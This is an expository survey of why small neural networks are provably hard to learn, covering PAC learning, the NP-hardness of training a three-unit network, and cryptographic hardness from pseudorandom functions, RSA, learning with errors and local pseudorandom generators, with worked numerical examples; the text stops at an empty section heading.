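# Cryptographic and statistical-query hardness of learning neural networks

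## What does it mean for a class of neural networks to be hard to learn?

Computational learning theory studies how much data and computing time a machine needs to learn a rule from examples. Its best-known theorems on the hardness of learning neural networks concern small networks, some with a single layer of units between input and output. Some of these theorems show that no efficient algorithm can learn every network of a given small size, if certain problems used to build ciphers are as hard as they appear. Others need no unproved assumption but apply only to algorithms that work from averages over the data. Meanwhile, engineers routinely train far larger networks with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that lowers its error.

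### Networks, targets and examples

A feedforward neural network computes a function by passing numbers through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and a constant, and applies a fixed function to the sum. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. Papers count depth differently, and many say that a network with one hidden layer has depth two.

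Hardness for threshold networks carries over to ReLU networks if the size of the weights is unlimited. For an integer z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) is 0 when z ≤ 0 and 1 when z ≥ 1, which is what a threshold unit computes. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir (2014) use this in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* to show that, on binary inputs, a ReLU network with twice as many units can compute the same function as any threshold network.

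The hypothesis class is the set of functions a network with a fixed architecture can compute as its weights vary. The target is the unknown function in this class that produces the labels, and the input distribution determines how likely each input is. A learner receives labelled examples, each an input x paired with the target's output f(x), and has to predict the target's output on new inputs.

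A class of neural networks is hard to learn if every efficient algorithm fails on some network in the class, possibly a different one for each algorithm. The term doesn't apply to a single network because, as Pitt and Valiant observe in *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, any one function is trivially learnable by a program that has the function written into it.

### PAC learning and its variants

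The usual meaning of "learn" goes back to Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, who asked for a procedure that provably works, on whole classes of functions, in a feasible number of steps. The model now goes by the name of probably approximately correct, or PAC, learning. In the standard modern form, which Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, sets out, the learner receives independent examples (x, f(x)), where f is an unknown member of the class H and x comes from an unknown distribution D. With probability at least 1 − δ it must output a predictor h whose chance of error on a fresh input from D is at most ε:

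Pr[h(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε.

The learner must succeed for every target f in H, every input distribution D, and every ε and δ between 0 and 1. It is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially in the number n of inputs, the size of the target, 1/ε and 1/δ. The predictor h must also be quick to evaluate. Otherwise, the learner could output a program that searches all networks for one that fits the data and then applies it, which would only postpone the search until prediction. When the target outputs real numbers, the average squared difference between h(x) and f(x) usually replaces the error probability.

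For example, suppose the target is a conjunction, an AND of some input bits and negated input bits. The learner starts with the AND of all 2n literals (each bit and its negation) and, for every positive example, removes the literals that are false on it. It never removes a literal that belongs to the target, so the remaining conjunction fits all the data. For any fixed ε and δ, a number of examples proportional to n is enough.

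Later theorems vary this definition, for example in the input distributions they consider. Valiant's learner must work for every distribution, so a proof of hardness needs only one hard distribution, which may not resemble any found in nature. Pitt and Valiant acknowledge this about their own proofs. Other theorems address whether learning becomes feasible when the distribution is simple and fixed in advance, such as uniformly random bits or Gaussian vectors.

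Labels may also be imperfect. In random classification noise, each label flips independently with some probability below one half. In agnostic learning, no member of the class has to fit the data, and the learner must do almost as well as the best member. Agnostic learning can be much harder than learning from clean labels. A single threshold unit defines a halfspace, the set of points on one side of a plane. When the labels are clean, linear programming can find a halfspace that fits them in polynomial time. But Servedio reports that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a halfspace that is right on 51% of a data set, even when some halfspace is right on 99% of it.

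Hardness also depends on what the learner is allowed to output. A proper learner must return a member of H, such as a network with the same architecture as the target, while an improper learner may return any predictor that is quick to evaluate. Practitioners are improper learners in this sense whenever they train a network larger than they think the task requires.

Finally, one can ask for less accuracy. A strong learner must reach any error ε the user chooses, while a weak learner need only beat the best constant guess by at least 1/poly(n). If learning must succeed on every distribution, weak and strong learning are equivalent, because boosting turns a weak learner into a strong one by rerunning it on reweighted data and combining the resulting predictors. On a fixed distribution, boosting can fail because the reweighted data no longer follow that distribution. One example is the class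 of monotone Boolean functions, whose output never drops from 1 to 0 when an input bit rises from 0 to 1. As Servedio recounts, on uniformly random inputs an efficient algorithm learns all of them with error below one half by a margin of order log(n)/√n, and no polynomial-time algorithm can improve on that order.

A hardness result is stronger when the learning task it rules out is easier. For example, ruling out even weak, improper learning from clean labels on a simple, known distribution is a much stronger result than ruling out proper learning on an arbitrary distribution.

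### Representation, data and computation

Learning with neural networks could fail because the networks lack expressive power, or because there is too little data or computing time. Livni and colleagues examine these three limits separately and find that only computing time is a serious obstacle.

A neural network of moderate size can represent any rule that a fast program could follow. If a Turing machine computes a function in T steps, then some threshold network also computes it, with a number of layers proportional to T and a number of units proportional to T².

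Data are not the bottleneck either, and the argument is short enough to give in full. Call a function bad if its error exceeds ε. A given bad function agrees with m independent examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If the class has |H| members, the chance that any bad one agrees with all the examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). This falls to δ when

m = (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

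With that many examples, every member of H that fits them all is accurate enough, except with probability δ.

A network with 1,000 weights of 32 bits each has 2³²⁰⁰⁰ possible weight settings, so the class has at most that many functions and ln|H| is at most about 22,181. For 1% error with 99% confidence, the formula gives (22,181 + 4.6)/0.01, or about 2.2 million examples. Cutting the risk of failure from one in a hundred to one in a million adds fewer than a thousand examples.

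The formula does not provide a way to find a function that fits. Exhaustive search would try up to 2³²⁰⁰⁰ settings, a number with 9,633 digits. A machine that tested 10¹⁸ settings a second for more than twice the age of the universe would test about 10³⁶ of them. The gap widens as networks grow, because each additional weight raises the number of examples by about 2,200 but multiplies the number of settings by more than four billion.

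A very large class can still be easy to search if it has the right structure. There are 2ⁿ parity functions on n bits, each of which computes whether an odd number of bits in a chosen set are 1. Each noiseless example gives a linear equation about which bits are in the set, so Gaussian elimination can find a parity function that fits the examples in polynomial time. Showing that exhaustive search is slow therefore doesn't prove that a class is hard to learn, because a hardness theorem has to rule out every efficient algorithm.

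Nobody can yet prove unconditionally that a class of neural networks is hard for every efficient algorithm to learn. If P = NP, meaning that any problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, then fast algorithms would find a well-fitting function in any reasonable class, and with enough samples that function would also predict well on new data. A hardness theorem that covers all efficient algorithms must therefore assume at least that P ≠ NP. The alternative is to restrict what the algorithm may see, as the theorems on statistical queries (requests for averages over the data) do.

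### A three-unit network that is hard to fit

The search problem is already hard for tiny networks. In the late 1980s, Blum and Rivest's *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* studied a network with n input bits, two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit. It proved that deciding whether any weights make the network reproduce all the labels in a given list of labelled inputs is NP-complete. This means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. J. Stephen Judd's earlier hardness proofs had needed irregular networks that grew with the number of inputs.

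Their proof starts from a puzzle called set splitting, itself NP-complete. Given a finite set and a list of its subsets, the task is to divide the set into two parts so that no listed subset lies wholly inside one part. Blum and Rivest turn each such puzzle into training data:

- the point with all coordinates 0 gets a positive label;
- for each element, the point with a single 1 in that element's position gets a negative label;
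- for each listed subset, the point with 1s in the positions of its members gets a positive label.

For the set {1, 2, 3} with subsets {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the negative points are 100, 010 and 001, and the positive points are 000, 110 and 011. Each hidden unit defines a plane through the space. Suppose the output unit is positive exactly when both hidden units are. Then each negative point must lie on the negative side of at least one plane, so the two planes sort the elements into two parts. If the points for all members of a listed subset were on the negative side of the same plane, their sum would be too, because the plane comes from a linear function. But that sum is the subset's positive point, which must be on the positive side of both planes. Weights that fit the data therefore yield a valid split, here {2} and {1, 3}, and any valid split yields weights that fit. Six extra points in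 three added dimensions rule out the other ways the output unit could combine the two planes.

An argument that Pitt and Valiant had used for logical formulas shows that hardness of fitting implies hardness of proper learning. Examples are drawn uniformly from a fixed list of m labelled points, and the learner must achieve an error below 1/m. A single mistake on the list gives an error of at least 1/m, so a successful proper learner must return weights that fit every point. It would then solve an NP-complete problem in randomised polynomial time.

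### Why that does not settle the matter

The reduction applies only to a learner that must return that particular network. Blum and Rivest give an example in which returning a different kind of network avoids the hardness. If the output unit computes XOR (true when exactly one hidden unit fires), fitting the three-unit network is again NP-complete, at least when inputs may take three values. But a single threshold unit that receives the original inputs and all their pairwise products can classify any data set that the XOR network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. The single unit suffices because two linear expressions have opposite signs exactly when their product is negative, and that product is quadratic in the inputs.

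A cleaner case is the 3-term DNF formula, an OR of three ANDs such as (x₁ AND x₂) OR (x₃ AND NOT x₄) OR x₅. Learning these formulas properly is hard because the data can encode the problem of colouring a graph's vertices with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Each vertex becomes a positive example with a 0 only in its own position, and each edge becomes a negative example with 0s at its two ends. The formula's three terms correspond to the three colours, and some formula fits the data exactly when the graph has a valid colouring. Unless NP-complete problems have fast randomised algorithms, no efficient learner can always return an accurate 3-term DNF.

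An improper learner can avoid the difficulty by writing its answer as a 3-CNF formula, an AND of clauses with at most three literals each. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that every 3-term DNF equals such a formula, with one clause for each way of picking one literal from each term. If some term is true, every clause contains a true literal, so the formula is true. If all three terms are false, picking a false literal from each gives a false clause, so the formula is false. There are only about (2n)³ possible clauses over n variables, so the learner can use the striking-out method for conjunctions with clauses in place of literals. It starts with all the clauses and deletes every one that is false on a positive example.

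Using the richer class requires more data. With 100 input bits, there are at most 3³⁰⁰ three-term formulas, and the sample formula gives about 33,000 examples for 1% error and 99% confidence. The richer class has up to 2^8,000,000 members, for which the same formula gives about 555 million examples. That number is large but grows only polynomially with the number of input bits, whereas checking 3³⁰⁰ formulas one by one is infeasible. Pitt and Valiant draw the seemingly paradoxical conclusion that 3-term DNF formulas are not properly learnable, under the same assumption, but the larger class that also contains every 3-CNF formula is.

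The colouring argument does not extend directly to improper learners, because its distribution is concentrated on a short list of points. A lookup table of those points predicts every label correctly even if the graph has no colouring, so a learner's success reveals nothing about the graph. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2013), in *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity*, identify this as the central obstacle in the field, since the standard reductions from NP-hard problems do not seem to apply to improper learning. Sharper results on fitting do not remove the obstacle. Abrahamsen, in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete*, shows that finding weights with total error below a given threshold is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, a problem that probably lies outside NP. But this theorem is also about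 finding weights for a given network, so it does not cover improper learners.

Valiant's 1984 paper already suggested another way to prove hardness, using ciphers. Theorems that take this approach apply to improper learners, which may output hypotheses outside the class, even when a small network with one hidden layer produced every label. Yet gradient descent trains much larger networks on images and text. Windows on Theory's *Puzzles of modern machine learning* describes such data as unusually amenable to neural networks, although the same networks can struggle with something as simple as a parity. It is unclear what real learning problems have that the provably hard ones lack.

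## How does a cipher become a small network that no efficient algorithm can learn?

A secure cipher hides messages from anyone who lacks the key, however many encrypted messages they collect. An efficient algorithm that could learn the decryption rule from examples would break the cipher, so no such algorithm can exist if the cipher is secure. To extend this result to neural networks, one must also show that a small network can compute the decryption rule.

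### Functions that look random

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a standard candidate, because nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, in *How to Construct Random Functions*, used one-way functions to build pseudorandom functions. A pseudorandom family has one function f_s for each n-bit key s, and anyone who knows s can compute f_s quickly. Someone without the key can request the function's value at any inputs but cannot tell in polynomial time whether the answers come from f_s or from independent coin tosses.

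According to Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions*, the construction can start from any pseudorandom generator that turns n random bits into 2n bits that look random. Later work obtained such generators from every one-way function. To evaluate f_s(x), the construction applies the generator to s and splits the result into two halves. It keeps the left half if the first bit of x is 0 and the right half if it is 1, then repeats the process with that half and the next bit of x. A 128-bit input takes 128 applications of the generator, although the tree of possible paths has 2¹²⁸ leaves.

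Valiant's 1984 paper observed that pseudorandom functions cannot be learned efficiently, and Servedio sets out the argument. Suppose an efficient algorithm could learn every function that a small circuit computes. We could then test whether an unknown function f is pseudorandom or truly random by labelling random inputs with f, running the learner on them, and checking the resulting predictor on fresh inputs. If f is pseudorandom, the predictor does clearly better than chance. If f is truly random, its values on fresh inputs are independent of the training data, so the predictor is right about half the time. The learner would therefore distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones, which by definition no efficient algorithm can do. The argument rules out even weak learning on uniformly random inputs, and it still holds if the learner can choose which inputs to have labelled.

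Data are not the bottleneck here either. For 128-bit keys, the counting bound gives about 9,300 examples for 1% error with 99% confidence.

Polynomial-size threshold networks can carry out any fast computation, so they are hard to learn as a class if one-way functions exist. However, these networks may have many layers. Servedio reports that Naor and Reingold reduced the number to five layers of majority gates (threshold units with equal weights), four of them hidden. Their result assumes that it is hard to factor products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 when divided by 4. The proof for a single hidden layer came from public-key encryption.

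### Training data from a public key

In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes one key for encrypting messages and keeps another for decrypting them. Kearns and Valiant used this to make an argument about learning in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*. An eavesdropper can choose a random bit and encrypt it with the public key. The ciphertext and the bit together form a correctly labelled example of the decryption function, and the eavesdropper can make as many of these examples as they like without being able to decrypt anything.

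Klivans and Sherstov show in *Cryptographic Hardness for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* that if a public-key system is secure, no efficient algorithm can even weakly learn a class that contains its decryption function for every key. If such an algorithm existed, an attacker who intercepted a ciphertext w could use the public key to generate a training set, run the learner to get a predictor h, and output h(w). If h is right with probability ½ + δ on a random ciphertext, the attacker outputs 1 more often on encryptions of 1 than on encryptions of 0, by a margin of 2δ. For example, 51% accuracy gives a margin of two percentage points. In a secure system, every efficient attacker's margin must shrink faster than any inverse polynomial in the key length, which rules out such a learner.

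Some ciphers occasionally decrypt a message wrongly, which puts a wrong label in the training set. Klivans and Sherstov show that this does no harm if the errors are so rare that the training set probably contains none.

The attacker only evaluates h, so the argument covers improper learners. A lookup table of the training examples, which defeats the graph-colouring argument, does not help here. Encryption uses fresh randomness each time, so the intercepted ciphertext is almost certainly not in the table.

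Key generation and encryption can be arbitrarily complicated, since only the decryption functions have to be in the class. Ciphers with simpler decryption therefore give hardness theorems for simpler classes. Kearns and Valiant also simplified decryption by moving part of the computation into the input, which Servedio illustrates with the RSA cipher. In one version of RSA, the public key is a product N of two primes, a message x encrypts to x³ modulo N, and a ciphertext y decrypts to y^d modulo N for a secret exponent d. With the primes 5 and 11, N is 55 and d is 27. The message 2 encrypts to 8, and decryption recovers it by computing 8²⁷ modulo 55.

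The usual way to compute 8^27 modulo 55 starts by squaring repeatedly to get the powers of 8 with exponents 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Modulo 55, these are 8, 9, 26, 16 and 36. Each squaring depends on the result of the one before it, so this seems to need a deep circuit. But squaring doesn't require the secret exponent, so the learner's input can be the whole list of powers. The decryption function then only has to multiply the entries that the secret exponent selects. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, it multiplies 8, 9, 16 and 36, and the product leaves remainder 2. Learning this new function is no easier than learning the old one, because anyone can compute the list from the ciphertext.

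Using this device, Kearns and Valiant showed that Boolean formulas, finite automata and majority circuits with a constant number of layers are hard to learn, under assumptions such as the difficulty of factoring. The input distribution is odd because every input is a list of numbers, each the square of the one before. Even when given this list, a network still has to multiply many large numbers. To prove hardness for networks with one hidden layer, Klivans and Sherstov used ciphers with a different decryption method.

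### Learning with errors

Regev (2024), in *On Lattices, Learning with Errors, Random Linear Codes, and Cryptography*, a revised version of a 2005 paper, describes a cipher whose decryption needs little more than a weighted sum. Its security rests on the learning with errors problem, or LWE. The secret s is a list of n numbers modulo a prime p. Each sample consists of a random list a of the same length and the number

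b = a₁s₁ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod p),

where e is a small random error from a rounded bell curve. The task is to find s from many samples.

Gaussian elimination would find s from about n equations if they had no errors. But elimination adds many equations together, so the errors accumulate. Regev analyzes this for equations modulo 2 in which each right-hand side is wrong with a fixed probability. Combining about n equations gives a guess for one bit of the secret that is right with probability only ½ + 2^(−Θ(n)), so the procedure would need exponentially many repetitions.

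When p is a prime of polynomial size, telling LWE samples from pairs in which b is uniformly random is as hard as finding the secret, though it seems easier. An algorithm that can tell the two apart can be used to find s₁. To test a guess k for s₁, we add a random number l to a₁ and l·k to b in each sample. The results are still LWE samples if the guess is right, and uniformly random if it is wrong. We can therefore find s₁ by testing each of its p possible values, and recover the other coordinates the same way.

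Regev's evidence that LWE is hard comes from lattices. A lattice is the set of all whole-number combinations of n basis vectors in n-dimensional space. In the gap shortest vector problem, GapSVP, the input is a lattice and a length d. The shortest nonzero lattice vector either has length at most d or is longer than γd, and the task is to decide which. The problem gets easier as the approximation factor γ grows. A related problem, SIVP, is to find n linearly independent lattice vectors whose lengths are within a given factor of the best possible.

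Let αp be the width of the error distribution. Regev proved that if αp is greater than 2√n, an efficient algorithm for LWE gives an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating GapSVP and SIVP to within a factor of about n/α, ignoring logarithmic terms. The proof starts by sampling extremely long lattice vectors, which is easy. Each round uses the LWE algorithm and a quantum step to turn the current samples into vectors that are typically less than half as long. 3n rounds are enough to reach short vectors.

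The reduction turns any lattice into random LWE samples, so an algorithm that solves LWE on random samples would also solve the lattice problems in the worst case. Peikert later removed the quantum step for GapSVP, but not for SIVP. His version needs an exponentially large modulus unless one assumes that a non-standard variant of GapSVP is hard.

### Encrypting one bit modulo 17

Regev's cryptosystem uses a list of LWE samples as the public key and the secret s as the private key. Take p = 17 and s = (3, 5), with two public samples:

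- For a = (2, 4), the exact sum is 2·3 + 4·5 = 26, or 9 modulo 17. An error of +1 gives the sample ((2, 4), 10).
- For a = (5, 6), the exact sum is 5·3 + 6·5 = 45, or 11 modulo 17. The error is 0, so the sample is ((5, 6), 11).

To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random subset of the public samples. If the bit is 1, the sender also adds 8, which is half of 17 rounded down, to the second part of the sum. For example, adding both samples gives ((7, 10), 21), or ((7, 10), 4) modulo 17, which encrypts 0. Adding 8 gives ((7, 10), 12), which encrypts 1.

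The recipient computes 7·3 + 10·5 = 71, which is 3 modulo 17, and subtracts 3 from the second part. The encryption of 1 gives 12 − 3 = 9, which is nearer to 8 than to 0, and the encryption of 0 gives 4 − 3 = 1, which is nearer to 0. Both results are off by 1 because of the error in the first sample. Decryption works as long as the total error stays below about a quarter of the modulus.

This example offers no security, since there are only 289 possible secrets. In the real system, p lies between n² and 2n², and the public key has somewhat more than n log p samples. The security proof replaces the public key with uniformly random pairs. The sum of a random subset would then be almost exactly uniform, so the ciphertext would reveal almost nothing about the bit. An attacker who could decrypt with the real public key could therefore tell LWE samples from random pairs, and so solve LWE.

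The approximation factor follows from the need to decrypt correctly. A ciphertext contains the sum of roughly n log n errors, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of terms. To keep this sum below p/4, α has to be slightly smaller than 1/√n. The factor n/α is then about n^1.5, or around 11,000 in dimension 500, ignoring logarithmic terms. Breaking the cipher would thus give an efficient way to distinguish lattices with a nonzero vector of length 1 or less from lattices with none shorter than about 11,000.

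### Decryption with one hidden layer

Klivans and Sherstov turn this decryption rule into a network. They write the ciphertext in binary and reduce the coefficient of each bit modulo p. In the example, a₁, a₂ and b have five bits each, so the input has 15 bits. The bits of a₁ stand for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Multiplying these by s₁ = 3 and reducing modulo 17 gives the coefficients 3, 6, 12, 7 and 14. The coefficients for a₂ are 5, 10, 3, 6 and 12. Let S be b minus the two weighted sums of bits. For the encryption of 1, S = 12 − 21 − 16 = −25, which is 9 modulo 17, as before.

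S is a linear function of the input bits, with no reduction modulo 17 after the sum. It lies between −78 and 31 whatever the 15 bits are. The ciphertext decrypts to 0 when S falls in one of seven intervals (−72 to −65, −55 to −48, and so on in steps of 17) and to 1 otherwise, so decryption amounts to checking whether S lies outside all seven.

A quadratic inequality can check each interval. S is outside the interval from −38 to −31, for example, exactly when

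(S + 34.5)² > 12.25.

For the encryption of 1, S is −25 and the left side is 90.25, so the condition holds, as do the other six. For the encryption of 0, S is −33 and the left side is 2.25, so the condition fails. Decryption is thus an AND of seven quadratic inequalities in the input bits.

Adding the product of every pair of bits to the inputs makes these inequalities linear, as in Blum and Rivest's XOR example, so each inequality now needs only one threshold unit. The 15 bits have 105 pairs, so the network has 120 inputs. Its output unit fires only when all seven hidden units fire. Supplying the products doesn't weaken the cipher because, as with the RSA squares, anyone can compute them from a ciphertext.

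For general n, the network needs at most about n log p hidden units and (n log p)²/2 inputs. With n = 256 and a 17-bit modulus, that is about 4,350 hidden units and 9.5 million inputs. The number of hidden units is close to the square root of the number of inputs. With enough extra inputs that are always 0, a network with N inputs needs only N^ε hidden units, for any fixed ε > 0. This padding increases the input size only polynomially, so an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in N would still break the cipher in polynomial time.

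It follows that, for any constant ε > 0, a polynomial-time PAC learner for intersections of N^ε halfspaces would give a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for approximating the shortest vector problem and the shortest independent vectors problem (SIVP) within a factor of about n^1.5. This holds even if the weights are integers of at most polynomial size. An intersection of halfspaces is an AND of threshold units, so the result applies to threshold networks with one hidden layer, and to ReLU networks with twice as many hidden units.

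Klivans and Sherstov prove a companion result with an earlier cipher by Regev, whose private key is a real number. Decryption multiplies the ciphertext by a number derived from the key and checks whether the product is close to a whole number, which again amounts to checking whether the ciphertext lies in one of a list of intervals. In this case an efficient learner would give a non-quantum algorithm, but for the narrower problem of finding the shortest vector in lattices where that vector is shorter than every non-parallel one by a factor of about n^1.5.

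These assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP. Klivans and Sherstov note that some versions of the shortest vector problem are NP-hard to approximate within small constant factors, but that some lattice problems are unlikely to be NP-hard for factors as large as √n. A fast algorithm for the factor n^1.5 could therefore exist even if P ≠ NP.

The result about intersections needs the products of input bits because decryption includes parity as a special case, and no intersection of polynomially many halfspaces can compute parity from the bits alone. Parity arises when a ciphertext is arranged so that the final result is 8k modulo 17, which for small k is near 8 when k is odd and near 0 when k is even. A network whose output unit can also use negative weights does not need the products, because two threshold units applied to S can mark the ends of each interval. The method does not apply directly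 to DNF formulas of polynomial size, because they cannot compute parity.

### Ciphertexts as inputs and keys as weights

The theorem needs the number of hidden units to grow with the number of inputs. If the lattice problems take exponential time even on a quantum computer, the padding argument of Klivans and Sherstov rules out efficient learning whenever the number of halfspaces grows faster than log N. Under the same assumption, *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces* (Tiegel, 2026) lowers this threshold to log log N.

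Tiegel's proof uses no cipher, but its labels also alternate between intervals along a hidden direction. Klivans and Sherstov use one quadratic inequality per interval, whereas Tiegel uses polynomials of degree 2d, each of which can exclude d intervals. This reduces the number of halfspaces but raises the number of inputs to roughly n^(2d). Tiegel reports that nobody has found either a polynomial-time algorithm for learning intersections of two halfspaces on arbitrary distributions or evidence that improper learning is hard in this case.

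A more serious limitation is that the inputs are ciphertexts. In Klivans and Sherstov's construction, most input coordinates are products of other coordinates. The original bits encode a ciphertext in which b minus the secret weighted sum is almost always close to 0 or p/2, so the input distribution depends on the same secret as the target function. PAC learning allows this, but an algorithm that learned all these networks from uniformly random bits and failed on ciphertexts would not break the cipher or contradict the theorem. Neither would one that learned them only from Gaussian inputs, so hardness for Gaussian inputs needs a separate proof.

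The weights are also special, because the keys correspond to only a tiny part of the class of all networks of that size. In the example, two numbers from 0 to 16 determine all 847 weights and constants of the seven hidden units. If LWE is hard, it is hard for almost all keys, since Regev shows that an attack on even an inverse-polynomial fraction of them would be enough to solve it. But weights drawn independently at random would almost never match any key, so the theorem does not rule out an efficient algorithm that learns most networks with random weights.

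## Do ordinary inputs or random weights remove the hardness?

The cipher-based proofs use ciphertexts as inputs and weights that encode a secret key, so learning might be easy when the inputs are ordinary, such as random bits or Gaussian vectors, or when the weights are random. Researchers have tested both possibilities, mostly with proofs that start from random puzzles instead of ciphers.

### Random constraints

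In 2013, Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz proposed basing the hardness of improper learning on the difficulty of refuting random constraint problems. Later papers rely on one such problem, K-SAT. A K-SAT formula is a list of constraints, each an OR of K variables or negated variables. With enough constraints per variable, a random formula almost certainly has no satisfying assignment. The refutation problem is to tell random formulas from satisfiable ones.

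The problem gets easier as the number of constraints grows. Daniely and Vardi (2020), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks with Natural Weights*, report that for K = 10 the best known algorithms need on the order of n⁵ constraints on n variables. They assume that for every d there is some K for which no efficient algorithm succeeds with only nᵈ constraints.

A reduction turns the formula's constraints into labelled examples. If the formula is satisfiable, a satisfying assignment gives the weights of a network that fits every label. If the formula is random, the labels are independent random bits. As in the argument about pseudorandom functions, one can train the learner on some of the examples and test its predictor on the rest, so the proof also covers improper learners.

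### A generator that supplies the labels

Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, take their examples from a generator that Goldreich proposed in 2000. It stretches a secret seed of n random bits into a much longer string. For each output bit, the generator picks k seed positions at random, publishes them, and applies a fixed rule P to the seed bits in those positions. The generator is local because k stays constant as n grows. One candidate for P XORs several bits together with the majority of several others.

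The assumption is that for every power nˢ there are some k and P for which nˢ output bits look random, meaning that any efficient algorithm's probability of answering "generator" differs by at most 1/3 between the generator's output and coin tosses.

A small network can compute these output bits from the published positions. For example, if the four-bit seed is 1011 and P is the XOR of two seed bits, positions (1, 2) hold 1 and 0, so the output is 1. Positions (1, 3) hold 1 and 1, so the output is 0. This choice of P is insecure, because Gaussian elimination would find the seed.

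The network's input encodes each position as a block of n bits with a single 0 at that position. Positions (1, 2) become 0111 1011, and (1, 3) become 0111 1101. One hidden unit checks whether the seed has a 1 at the first position and a 0 at the second. The seed's only 0 is in place 2, so this holds when place 2 of the first block and places 1, 3 and 4 of the second are all 1. The unit adds these four bits, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU, which gives 1 for (1, 2) and 0 for (1, 3). A second unit checks for a 0 followed by a 1, and the network adds the two results. In general, the network has one hidden unit for each pattern that P maps to 1, so at most 2ᵏ units, and the seed determines their weights.

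An efficient learner for such networks would break the generator as follows:

1. Take nˢ lists of positions, each with a label. The labels are either the generator's output or coin tosses.
2. Encode the lists as inputs and run the learner on all the examples except n of them.
3. Measure the predictor's error on those n examples.
4. Answer "generator" if the error is at most 20%, and "random" otherwise.

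If the labels come from the generator, a small network fits them, so with probability at least 3/4 the learner returns a predictor with a true error of at most 10%. For large n, the measured error differs from the true error by ten percentage points or more with probability at most 1/20, so the procedure answers "generator" with probability at least 7/10. If the labels are coin tosses, the measured error is close to 50%, and the procedure answers "generator" with probability at most 1/20. The two probabilities differ by at least 0.65, which is well above 1/3.

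The amount of data the learner uses determines s, and s determines k, so 2ᵏ is a constant. Networks with one hidden layer are therefore hard to learn whenever the number of hidden units grows with n, however slowly. Klivans and Sherstov's theorem needed the number of hidden units to be a power of the number of inputs. With a stronger assumption about the XOR-majority rule, Daniely and Vardi also get a bound for a fixed number h of hidden units. If a conjecture by Applebaum and Lovett is right, learning takes time of order at least n^(h/21), or n¹⁰ for 210 hidden units.

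### From special inputs to ordinary bits

Unlike with ciphertexts, the input distribution in this construction doesn't depend on the secret. But the inputs still have exactly one 0 per block. Random bits sometimes have this form, and Daniely and Vardi use this fact. Suppose each input bit is 0 with probability 1/n, independently of the others. A block of n bits then contains exactly one 0 with probability about 1/e, so all k blocks do with probability about e^(−k). For k = 5 that is about one input in 150, however large n is.

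The attacker generates random inputs of this kind. Whenever an input encodes a list of positions, the attacker replaces it with the next list from the challenge and uses that list's label. The attacker labels all other inputs 1. Swapping one random encoding for another does not change the distribution, so the learner receives only independent biased bits.

The resulting theorem covers networks with one hidden layer and a ReLU on the output unit, even with only n^ε hidden units. Since most inputs have the uninformative label 1, the proof rules out high accuracy but not weak learning. For fair bits, a different encoding gives hardness for networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output unit, where no efficient algorithm can beat guessing by any fixed margin.

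### From bits to Gaussian inputs

Chen, Gollakota and colleagues (2022), in *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, explain clearly how Daniely and Vardi transfer hardness from bits to Gaussian vectors. Each original example (x, y) has a string x of fair bits and a label y = f(x), which is 0 or 1. The reduction draws a standard Gaussian number for each bit and sets its sign to plus if the bit is 1 and minus if it is 0. The result z is exactly a standard Gaussian vector, and x can be recovered from its signs. Learning f(sign(z)) from Gaussian inputs is therefore as hard as learning f from bits.

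However, the sign jumps at 0, and a ReLU network's output is continuous. The best a network can do is a ramp r(t) that rises from 0 at −δ to 1 at δ. With weights of unlimited size the ramp could be so steep that almost no input would land on it, but the theorems require weights of polynomial size. The construction therefore adds a gadget b(t), which is 1 when t is within δ of 0, falls to 0 at a distance of 2δ, and stays there. A few ReLUs can compute either function. The lifted network is

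F(z) = ReLU( f(r(z₁), …, r(z_d)) − b(z₁) − … − b(z_d) ).

If a coordinate is within δ of 0, the ramp gives a wrong bit, but the gadget subtracts 1 and the output is 0. (This requires f to be at most 1 on fractional inputs too. If it can be larger, a larger gadget does the job.) If no coordinate is that close to 0, the ramp equals the sign. In both cases

F(z) = ReLU( y − b(z₁) − … − b(z_d) ),

which anyone can compute from y and z without knowing f.

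For example, let δ = 0.01, x = 101 and y = 1, and suppose the three magnitudes are 0.8, 1.3 and 0.015. Then z is (0.8, −1.3, 0.015). The gadget is 0 for the first two coordinates and 0.5 for the third, so the new label is 0.5. If the last magnitude were 0.004, the label would be 0. The gadgets affect few inputs when δ is small, about 1.6% with 100 coordinates and δ = 0.0001.

Daniely and Vardi need bits that are mostly 1, so they cut the Gaussian at the point with probability 1/n below it, about −2.33 for n = 100. They prove that if local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm learns networks with two hidden layers and a ReLU on the output unit from standard Gaussian inputs. The hidden layers contain the ramps, the gadgets and f, and the output ReLU performs the final cut-off. Chen and colleagues count that output ReLU as a third hidden layer, so their summary describes the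 2021 theorem as a result for three hidden layers.

### Removing the output ReLU

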